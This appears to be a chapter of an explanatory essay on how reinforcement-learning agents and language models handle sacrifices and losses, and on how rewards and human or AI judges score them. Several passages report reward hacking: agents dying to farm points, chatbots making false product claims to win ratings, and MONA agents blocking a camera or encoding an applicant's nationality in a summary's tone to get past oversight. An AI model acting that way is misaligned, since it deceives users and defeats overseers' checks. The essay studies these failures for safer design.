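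The reward was the game score, with no deduction for dying. In each round of training, the researchers tested 798 slightly different versions of the agent's network and built the next version from the 50 that scored highest. They let each game continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had ended every training game at the first death, as some researchers do, the agent could not have repeated the trick.

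Whether this was an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was to complete levels, it was an exploit, because the agent had abandoned that aim. If the aim was a high score, the agent gave up a life, got it back and kept the points, which would be a sound sacrifice unless ordinary play would have scored more.

Agents playing Road Runner found a similar trick. The player is a bird that earns points for eating seed and knocking out the coyote chasing it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain that an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The reward came from the game score, so an agent that was bad at Level 2 could score more by dying. But an agent that keeps avoiding Level 2 doesn't get better at it. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human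 player would never get stuck this way.

In a third case, the agent killed itself despite a penalty for doing so. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's account of a Chinese news article, describes a simulated wolf that was supposed to hunt sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. Running into a boulder killed it and took away 1 point. During the first 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf got worse at hunting and learned to run into the boulder.

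Under these rules, ten seconds of fruitless chasing cost as much as a crash. Suppose a chase takes 20 seconds, and so costs 2 points, whether or not the wolf catches a sheep at the end. A wolf that succeeds in 5 per cent of its chases averages

10 × 0.05 − 2 = −1.5

and does better by crashing at once for −1. Chasing becomes the better choice only when the wolf succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. The same reward therefore favoured hunting for a competent wolf and dying for a beginner. One of the game's designers said that the main problem was too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

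### Fainting on purpose

In Pokémon games, a player "blacks out" when their whole team has fainted. According to Bulbapedia's *Black out*, the player then returns to the last Pokémon Center they visited, where the team recovers its health, and usually loses some money. Blacking out could be a sound sacrifice for a player who is lost in a cave and wants to return to the Pokémon Center anyway.

In early 2025, an Anthropic employee began streaming the company's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played Pokémon Red. To reach the next city, Claude had to cross a cave called Mt. Moon. *The Blackout Strategy* (Mills, 2025) describes how Claude blacked out partway through and wrote in its notes that it had woken up on the far side, when it was actually back where it had started. From then on, whenever Claude found itself in the cave, it tried to get its whole team to faint, at least eight times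 in a row. After each blackout, it searched for a nonexistent direct route to the city, wandered back into the cave and lost on purpose again.

Fainting did not help Claude progress. A viewer commenting on Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) reported that Claude would black out even when it was well on its way to the exit, losing the ground it had gained. Claude got through Mt. Moon after about 69 hours. Another viewer said this happened after a separate part of the system, which used Claude to check its own play, detected the loop. An earlier attempt had taken 78 hours, but the developers had since given Claude a better memory system, so the shorter time is not evidence that fainting helped.

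Claude was following an instruction to beat the game and earned no reward for fainting, so this was a blunder caused by a false belief, not a reward exploit. Mills also rejects the idea that it showed misaligned goals, and compares it to a climber getting stuck on a small hill because every step from there leads down.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same behaviour in Google's own model, which let its team faint in several parts of the game and lost half its money each time. Google attributes this to false statements that had built up in the text the model was working from. Blacking out does get a player out of a cave, but the player can walk out without losing any money.

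Newer models have finished the game. *On Getting Unstuck* reports that Claude beat Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts with successive models, as its memory and spatial reasoning improved. A personal blog post, *I Replicated the Vision Only Pokémon Run Anthropic Showcased*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 completed the game using only screenshots, and notes that Anthropic didn't say how many attempts this took.

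### Was the loss deliberate?

A sacrifice has to be deliberate, but some losses are accidents of training. Agents sometimes take random actions, and a network that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier.

Saunders and colleagues separated these causes in the table-tennis game Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen off limits, penalised the agent for trying to move its paddle there, and blocked each attempt. After the agent had mastered the game, it still tried about once in 80 games. When the researchers switched off further learning, it tried about once in 330 games, so most of the attempts had come from forgetting. When they also made it always take the action it rated highest, it stopped trying.

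A designer can apply the same test to any move that incurs a loss. If the agent stops making the move once its network is frozen and it always takes its top-rated action, the move was probably not part of a plan. The test is less reliable in games such as Stratego, where good players vary their moves at random to stay unpredictable. An agent might rightly make a sacrifice one time in five, and it would stop making that sacrifice under this test too.

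### Asking a stronger player

The most direct way to judge a deliberate loss is to have a stronger player, or the same program with much more search time, estimate the chance of winning after the sacrifice and after the best alternative. The sacrifice is sound if it gives the higher chance.

A sacrifice is worth the difference between the chance of winning after it and the chance after the best safe move. If the sacrifice leads to a 70 per cent chance and the best safe move leads to 55 per cent, the sacrifice is worth 15 percentage points. A common shortcut compares the chance of winning before and after the move instead, but this fails when the evaluator is good. An evaluator that has already found the sacrifice rates the position at 70 per cent both before and after it, so the change is zero.

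The result also depends on how far ahead the evaluator searches. A program that looks two moves ahead rejects the clearance sacrifice, but one that looks three moves ahead plays it, so the estimate is worth repeating with a deeper search. If the result keeps changing, it is still unclear whether the sacrifice is sound.

More search may not help if the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the agent. Early versions of AlphaZero made unsound attacks because they were equally bad at defending against them, so an evaluator from the same stage of training might well have rated those attacks as sound. When Claude played Pokémon, the part of the system that checked its play at first supported its belief that it had already crossed Mt. Moon. Saunders and colleagues trained a network to block deaths in Road Runner, but the agent found a way of dying that the network did not recognise. An evaluator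 that was trained differently or uses a different method is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

Even a perfect evaluator scores a move as if all later play will be perfect, so it will rate a queen sacrifice as sound when it needs six exact follow-up moves, even if the agent usually misses the fourth.

### Playing on without the loss

The designer can test whether a loss helps a particular agent by replaying the position, as in the credit-assignment method described earlier. The agent plays on from a saved game many times with the move that causes the loss, and equally many times with that move blocked. The designer then compares how often the agent achieves the true objective in each case.

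Estimating the value of a sacrifice precisely takes many games. In the earlier example, a player wins 55 games in 100 after giving up a rook and 40 in 100 after keeping it. If those figures came from 100 replays of each choice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The sacrifice probably helps, but the benefit could be very small or very large.

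A single win is weak evidence that a sacrifice was sound. If a sound sacrifice wins 55 per cent of the time and a blunder in the same position wins 30 per cent, a win is less than twice as likely after the sacrifice as after the blunder. People tend to remember a brilliant-looking sacrifice that came before a victory, so examples picked from a long record of games need extra care.

Saunders and colleagues ran something close to this test in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective barriers. A player can destroy part of a barrier and fire through the gap, which might be a useful sacrifice. The researchers prevented agents from shooting the barriers throughout training, and their performance didn't suffer. But the agents didn't appear to have been using this strategy anyway, so the result doesn't show whether a more skilled player would benefit from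 it.

The test can also favour whatever the agent usually does. An agent that always gives up its rook has practised the positions that follow and may play badly when it keeps the rook. Keeping the rook will then look worse than it is. The designer can reduce this bias by training the agent with the sacrifice blocked before comparing the results.

The designer has to block a repeated exploit for the rest of the game, because a Q\*bert agent prevented from making one jump can simply jump a few seconds later. The comparison must also use the true objective. For an agent that is weak on Level 2 of Road Runner, dying may look like a good idea when measured in points, but it looks like a failure when measured in levels completed.

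### Changing the opponent

A sacrifice that passes these tests may still depend on a particular opponent. This invented example gives the percentage of games an agent wins:

| Opponent | With the sacrifice | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Strong | 20 | 45 | −25 |

The sacrifice is right against a weak opponent but wrong against a strong one. An agent that can't tell which it is facing should make the sacrifice only if more than about 71 per cent of its opponents are weak. A designer who tests the sacrifice only against weak opponents will conclude that it is sound.

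The Q\*bert trick relies on a very weak opponent, since the enemy follows the agent off the edge every time. Against an enemy that stayed put, the agent would lose a life and gain nothing. The designer should therefore include opponents that have had a chance to adapt. One option is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it, as Ding did with the fighting-game agents. Copies of the agent are less useful because they may fail to punish the agent's mistakes. A sacrifice that works against every opponent tested could still fail against a new one.

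Small changes in the starting conditions can matter as much as a change of opponent. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second strange strategy in Q\*bert, in which the agent finished the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game stopped advancing and the agent collected close to a million points. They ran the same network 30 times, with a random wait of up to 30 steps before play began, and it scored low in 22 of them. Someone who saw only one of the other eight runs would have greatly overrated the strategy.

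### Checking the reward before training

A designer can also test the reward function without training an agent. The designer picks two recorded games, one of which people clearly prefer, such as an expert's win and a beginner's loss. The designer then adds up the reward each game would have earned, using the discount factor intended for training. If the worse game has the higher total, the reward function is faulty.

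*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to rewards from published research on self-driving cars. It compares an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. The paper examined ten studies and could estimate both returns for nine of them. In seven of those nine, the crashing trip had a higher return than staying parked.

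The same method can reveal a reward that discourages sacrifices, such as the chess reward described earlier. That reward gives 10 for winning but subtracts 14 for the clearance sacrifice, so it ranks a draw without captures above the forced win.

The choice of games matters because experts usually lose fewer pieces by accident than beginners do, so a reward that only counts lost pieces may rank most expert games correctly. It is more informative to compare two games that start from the same position, where one player gives up a piece and wins and the other keeps it and fails to win. If none of the people choosing the games knows that a certain sacrifice works, they won't include it.

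Passing the test doesn't mean an agent will play well. A reward given only for winning ranks every win above every draw, but an agent trained on it may still give up on a sacrifice before learning how to follow it up.

### What happens without the penalty

When a penalty makes an agent refuse good sacrifices, the obvious solution is to remove it. The wolf shows how this can backfire. With 20-second chases, the average rewards are:

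| Chases that succeed | Chase | Crash, with the penalty | Crash, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 15 per cent | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 25 per cent | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |

With the penalty, a wolf that catches a sheep in 15 per cent of its chases does better by hunting than by crashing into the boulder at once. Without the penalty, the same wolf does better by crashing, and hunting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. The penalty was too small to stop a beginner from crashing, but removing it would have made more wolves crash.

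The driving rewards failed in the same direction. A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked penalizes the crash too little relative to the progress made before it, and reducing the penalty would make this worse.

Saunders and colleagues provide some evidence that large penalties prevent losses. In each of their three games, agents with neither a penalty nor a human overseer caused the forbidden outcome more than ten thousand times. Agents with a large penalty caused it far less often, although the rate never seemed to settle at zero. A person had also blocked those agents' mistakes at the start of training, so the improvement wasn't due to the penalty alone. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by accepting the loss. Such a penalty makes sense when the agent should never accept the loss, but it would rule out every sacrifice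 in a game that sometimes requires one.

A designer who wants to allow sacrifices can look for whatever makes pointless deaths attractive. Suppose an agent plays in a team, loses 0.1 points for every second it is alive, and receives 10 if the team wins and 0 if it draws. With 50 seconds left, dying saves it 5 points. Without a penalty for dying, the agent should die immediately even when this doesn't help the team. A penalty of 5 would cancel that advantage, but with only 10 seconds left, a penalty of 1 would be enough, and a penalty of 5 would discourage useful sacrifices.

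It is simpler to keep subtracting 0.1 per second until the round ends, even after the agent dies, so that it can't avoid the penalty by dying. The designer can also subtract 0.1 for each death to discourage deaths that achieve nothing. Without discounting, the agent will still accept any death that raises the team's chance of winning instead of drawing by more than 1 percentage point.

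## Can human or AI judges score a sacrifice correctly?

Judges can score a sacrifice correctly if they see what it leads to or can foresee it. A judge who sees only the loss will tend to mark the sacrifice down, much as a running score does. This matters because designers often ask people or another AI system which of two pieces of play is better, and a program works out a reward from the answers, instead of writing the reward by hand.

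### Learning a reward from short clips

In the usual procedure, a person watches two clips of equal length and picks the better one. A program guesses the reward for each kind of event and uses a formula to calculate, from those rewards, the probability that a person would pick each clip. It then adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. An agent then trains on the learned reward.

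The formula has to assume something about how people choose. The most common assumption is that they go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. If the two clips have partial returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

This is the *logistic* function. It gives 0.5 when the two sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip pulls ahead.

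Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it is flawed to assume people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, meaning the sum of rewards within the clip. In one of their examples, a car escapes a crash by scraping along a wall, while another drives fast towards a wall and the clip ends just before it hits. The second clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, though most people would presumably prefer the first.

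They propose that people go by *regret*, which measures how far the play in a clip falls short of the best possible play. When chance plays no part, it is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the best return still available from a state. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The probability that a person prefers the first clip uses the same logistic function, with the second clip's regret minus the first's in place of R₁ − R₂.

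### Five steps of the duel

The two models differ on the Marine's Stimpack. One clip shows a Marine that uses a Stimpack at the start of the duel, and the other shows a Marine that just fights. The comparison covers the first five steps, without discounting, in units of 10 health.

The Stimpack costs 1 unit, and each of the five steps then brings a net gain of 0.05, so the partial return is −1 + 5 × 0.05 = −0.75. The ordinary Marine deals as much damage as it takes and scores 0. Under partial return, the probability that a judge prefers the Stimpack clip is

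1 / (1 + e^0.75) ≈ 0.32

To calculate regret, we also need the best possible return from each state. At the start, this is 0.5, the score of the whole duel with one Stimpack. After the five steps shown in the Stimpack clip, 25 steps remain, worth 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. The regret is 0.5 − (−0.75 + 1.25) = 0, because the Marine has made no mistake.

In the other clip, both Marines are down to 40 health. The best play now is to use the Stimpack late. The Marine pays 10 health, needs 40/1.5 ≈ 26.7 steps to kill its opponent, and loses another 26.7 health on the way. Its remaining score is 40 − 10 − 26.7 ≈ 3.3 health points, or 0.33 units, so the regret is 0.5 − (0 + 0.33) ≈ 0.17. The probability of preferring the Stimpack clip is then

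1 / (1 + e^−0.17) ≈ 0.54

That is only a slight preference, since waiting five steps is a small mistake and the Marine can still win. With longer clips, the two models converge:

| Length of clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 10 steps | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 20 steps | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The choice of unit changes how strongly the judge favors a clip, but not which clip it favors. If health were measured in single points, the five-step probabilities would be below 0.001 and about 0.84.

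### What the program learns from the choices

A low score for one clip doesn't necessarily spoil the learned reward. Suppose judges rate each clip by the damage score within it, and the program is designed on that assumption. With enough clips from all stages of the fight, the program learns that using a Stimpack loses 10 points and that each later step gains half a point. An agent that looks far enough ahead can add these up and use the Stimpack.

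This fails when the true objective is to win and the clip ends before anyone wins. Knox and colleagues give chess, Go and football as examples of games in which the reward stays constant until the end. Partial return gives the same score to a clip in which a player blunders a queen and a clip in which a player gives up a queen on the way to checkmate, because both contain a reward of 0. Real judges are unlikely to choose between them at random. If they judge by the pieces lost, the program will learn to reward material, and the agent will refuse sacrifices for the same reasons as before.

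Suppose instead that the judges understand the Stimpack and choose by regret, while the program still models their choices by partial return. The program then treats how each action compares with the best one as its reward. The best action gets a reward of about 0 and every worse action gets a negative one, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead would use the Stimpack. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mismatch.

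Partial return causes a problem in games of varying length, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. The program therefore can't determine which constant is right. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the agent maximizes that reward by never reaching the goal.

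The opposite mismatch is worse for sacrifices. If judges go by the visible loss and prefer the Stimpack clip only 32 per cent of the time, a program that assumes regret will infer that using the Stimpack was a mistake and look for a reward function that penalises it. The regret model therefore helps only when judges can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise.

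### How people chose

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking participants to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per step depending on the road. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van themselves. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

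They measured each model's average *loss*, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing at random gave 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Very roughly, partial return gave a typical choice a 54 per cent probability and regret gave it 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts a single choice well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

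Both models led to nearly optimal driving when they had many choices to learn from, but the regret model did so more often when there were few. These participants knew the rules and could see the whole map, including the destination, which made it easier to judge what a clip would lead to. A spectator watching five seconds of an unfamiliar strategy game has much less information for making that judgment.

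Designers could also try to change how people choose, an idea that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores. For sacrifices, this might mean teaching judges to consider the position a player has reached as well as what the player lost.

### Judging after the outcome

Judges need less foresight if they see the consequences before they decide. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training from human feedback, the judge rates a conversation as soon as it ends. In *RLHS*, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they wanted, and the judge then rates the conversation. During training, a language model also stood in for the human judge.

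They then had 200 people use one of two versions of the chatbot to shop for products whose features were hidden. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
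|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one gave much worse advice. In the simulated tests, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings often made false claims about the products, and the customer found out only later.

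That is the reverse of a sacrifice, which looks bad at first and turns out well. The same remedy should help with both, because it lets the judge see the result before scoring. In the duel, extending the clip from 5 steps to 30 raises the partial-return probability from 0.32 to 0.62. But Liang and colleagues did not test games or any choice in which the user had to accept a loss first.

Hindsight was also limited in their experiment, because participants who bought nothing received no further information and never found out what they had missed. Likewise, a judge of the Marine's duel has to see it play out both with and without the Stimpack to notice that refusing the Stimpack was a mistake.

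Luck also makes sacrifices hard to score. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. On average, the gamble gains 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 9. Judges who compare single outcomes without making mistakes will rank the win first, then the safe result, then the loss in both cases, so their rankings can't show whether the gamble was right. To score a risky sacrifice, a judge would need to see many continuations or judge the decision instead of its result.

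### Judging before the outcome

*MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced one-step training with an overseer's approval, recommends that judges avoid using outcomes, because an agent rewarded for results can find a plan that scores well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. This exploit resembles a sacrifice because the agent takes extra steps now for a larger reward later. Training the agent for one step at a time removes the incentive for both exploits and sacrifices, unless the overseer approves of them.

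*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the original researchers released. Heath did not repeat the training runs. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5 per cent of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With one-step training and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

The approval in that test came from a calculation with the right behaviour built in. Heath also tried approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have needed better approval or just more training.

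Suppose that in the Marine's duel, approval equals the return the overseer expects from the remaining steps. Using the Stimpack earns −9.5 on the first step, and an overseer who understands the drug expects 29 more steps at +0.5 each, or 14.5. The total is +5, so the agent uses it. An overseer who doesn't know that the Stimpack speeds up firing expects the weakened Marine to die first, for a total of −10, so the agent doesn't use it.

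An overseer can approve a good sacrifice without having thought of it. *MONA* proves that if approval equals the return an expert would get by playing on after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. A chess player who would never have found a queen sacrifice may still see the checkmate once the queen is gone, and so approve the move. The method fails on moves whose value the overseer can't see even after they are played. According to the paper, AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder, would probably be hard or impossible to learn this way.

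A compromise is to let the agent also count the rewards of the next few steps. In the duel, it would accept the Stimpack without any approval if it counted at least 21 steps. But in Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon also made the exploit more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

The researchers don't recommend their method for current systems, and there is little reason to use it in chess or Go. Judging by outcomes is safer in those games because the result is exactly what the designer wants. Choosing between the two methods is harder when the outcome can mislead, as it does when the agent can block the camera.

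### Scoring each step of a language model's work

A *process reward model* is a trained judge that scores the intermediate steps of a language model's work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways to build process reward models. A typical one reads the problem and the steps so far, then gives a score between 0 and 1.

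The meaning of the score depends on the examples the model learned from. For the PRM800K dataset, people checked whether each step of a solution was correct, so a model trained on those labels judges whether a step looks right. This is often a good test in mathematics, because a false statement usually invalidates the proof. A chess move can be judged only by the rules and its effect on the game. A judge who relies on how moves usually look will mark down a move that leaves the queen where a pawn can take it.

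Other models estimate whether the work will eventually succeed. One way to label a step for training them is to have a language model finish the task from that point many times and count the successes. This method can reward a step that looks odd but works. BiRM, one of the models in the survey, scores both the correctness of the earlier steps and the chance of later success.

As with exact credit assignment, the score depends on who plays on. Take the earlier sacrifice that needs three correct follow-up moves, and suppose that the player wins by finding them all and otherwise loses. The safe alternative wins 40 per cent of the time, whoever plays on. If the player finds each correct move with probability q, the sacrifice gets a score of q³:

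| Chance of finding each move | Score of the sacrifice | Score of the safe move |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The sacrifice scores higher than the safe move only when q exceeds about 74 per cent. If the weakest player makes 16 attempts, there is a 78 per cent chance that all of them fail and the sacrifice scores 0. More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but it would settle at 0.02, so the designer needs a stronger player or a search for good continuations. OmegaPRM, another method in the survey, uses tree search to find the first mistake in a solution.

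Labels also go out of date. A judge trained on a weak model's labels will keep undervaluing the sacrifice after the agent has learned the follow-up. Zheng and colleagues describe a loop in which the improved agent produces new data for the next judge. This would gradually correct the undervaluation, as long as the agent still sometimes tries the sacrifice.

The harm from a judge's errors also depends on how the designer uses the scores. If the agent's reward is the change in a fixed judge's score, with a final score of zero and no discounting, this is potential-based shaping, so the errors don't change which play is best. But if a search program uses the scores to discard weak-looking lines, it discards a sacrifice with a score of 0.02 before reaching the winning move.

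Playing on also brings back the exploits that one-step training was meant to prevent, because a judge that scores a step by its results will credit a hidden trick as readily as a good sacrifice. In another *MONA* experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. When they based approval for the summary on the decision of a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

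Some judges write out their reasoning before scoring. In principle, such a judge could work through the moves after a sacrifice and find the checkmate. The score it gives would then depend on how well it plays chess.

### Language models that play chess

*Xiangqi-R1* (2025) presents a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained to play Chinese chess. Its training data included expert comments and evaluations from a game engine, and its reward combined several measures. An engine that searches deeply can recognise a sacrifice that a person would miss, so its evaluations may be a better training signal than a count of pieces.

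*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared ways of preparing models of the same size for reinforcement learning in chess. Models trained to directly name the best move played the strongest chess, but after reinforcement learning their written reasoning didn't match the moves they chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves played comparably well, and their reasoning did match. If a model gives up a rook but explains a different plan, its explanation won't help a judge decide whether the sacrifice is sound.

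A model's reasoning can also become incoherent. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) includes an answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave after reinforcement learning on chess with sparse rewards, and most of the answer is a string of unrelated words. This single example doesn't show how often that happens or whether more frequent rewards would prevent it.

None of these three projects was designed to study sacrifices, and it is hard to find a direct test of how language models trained with step-by-step rewards handle them.
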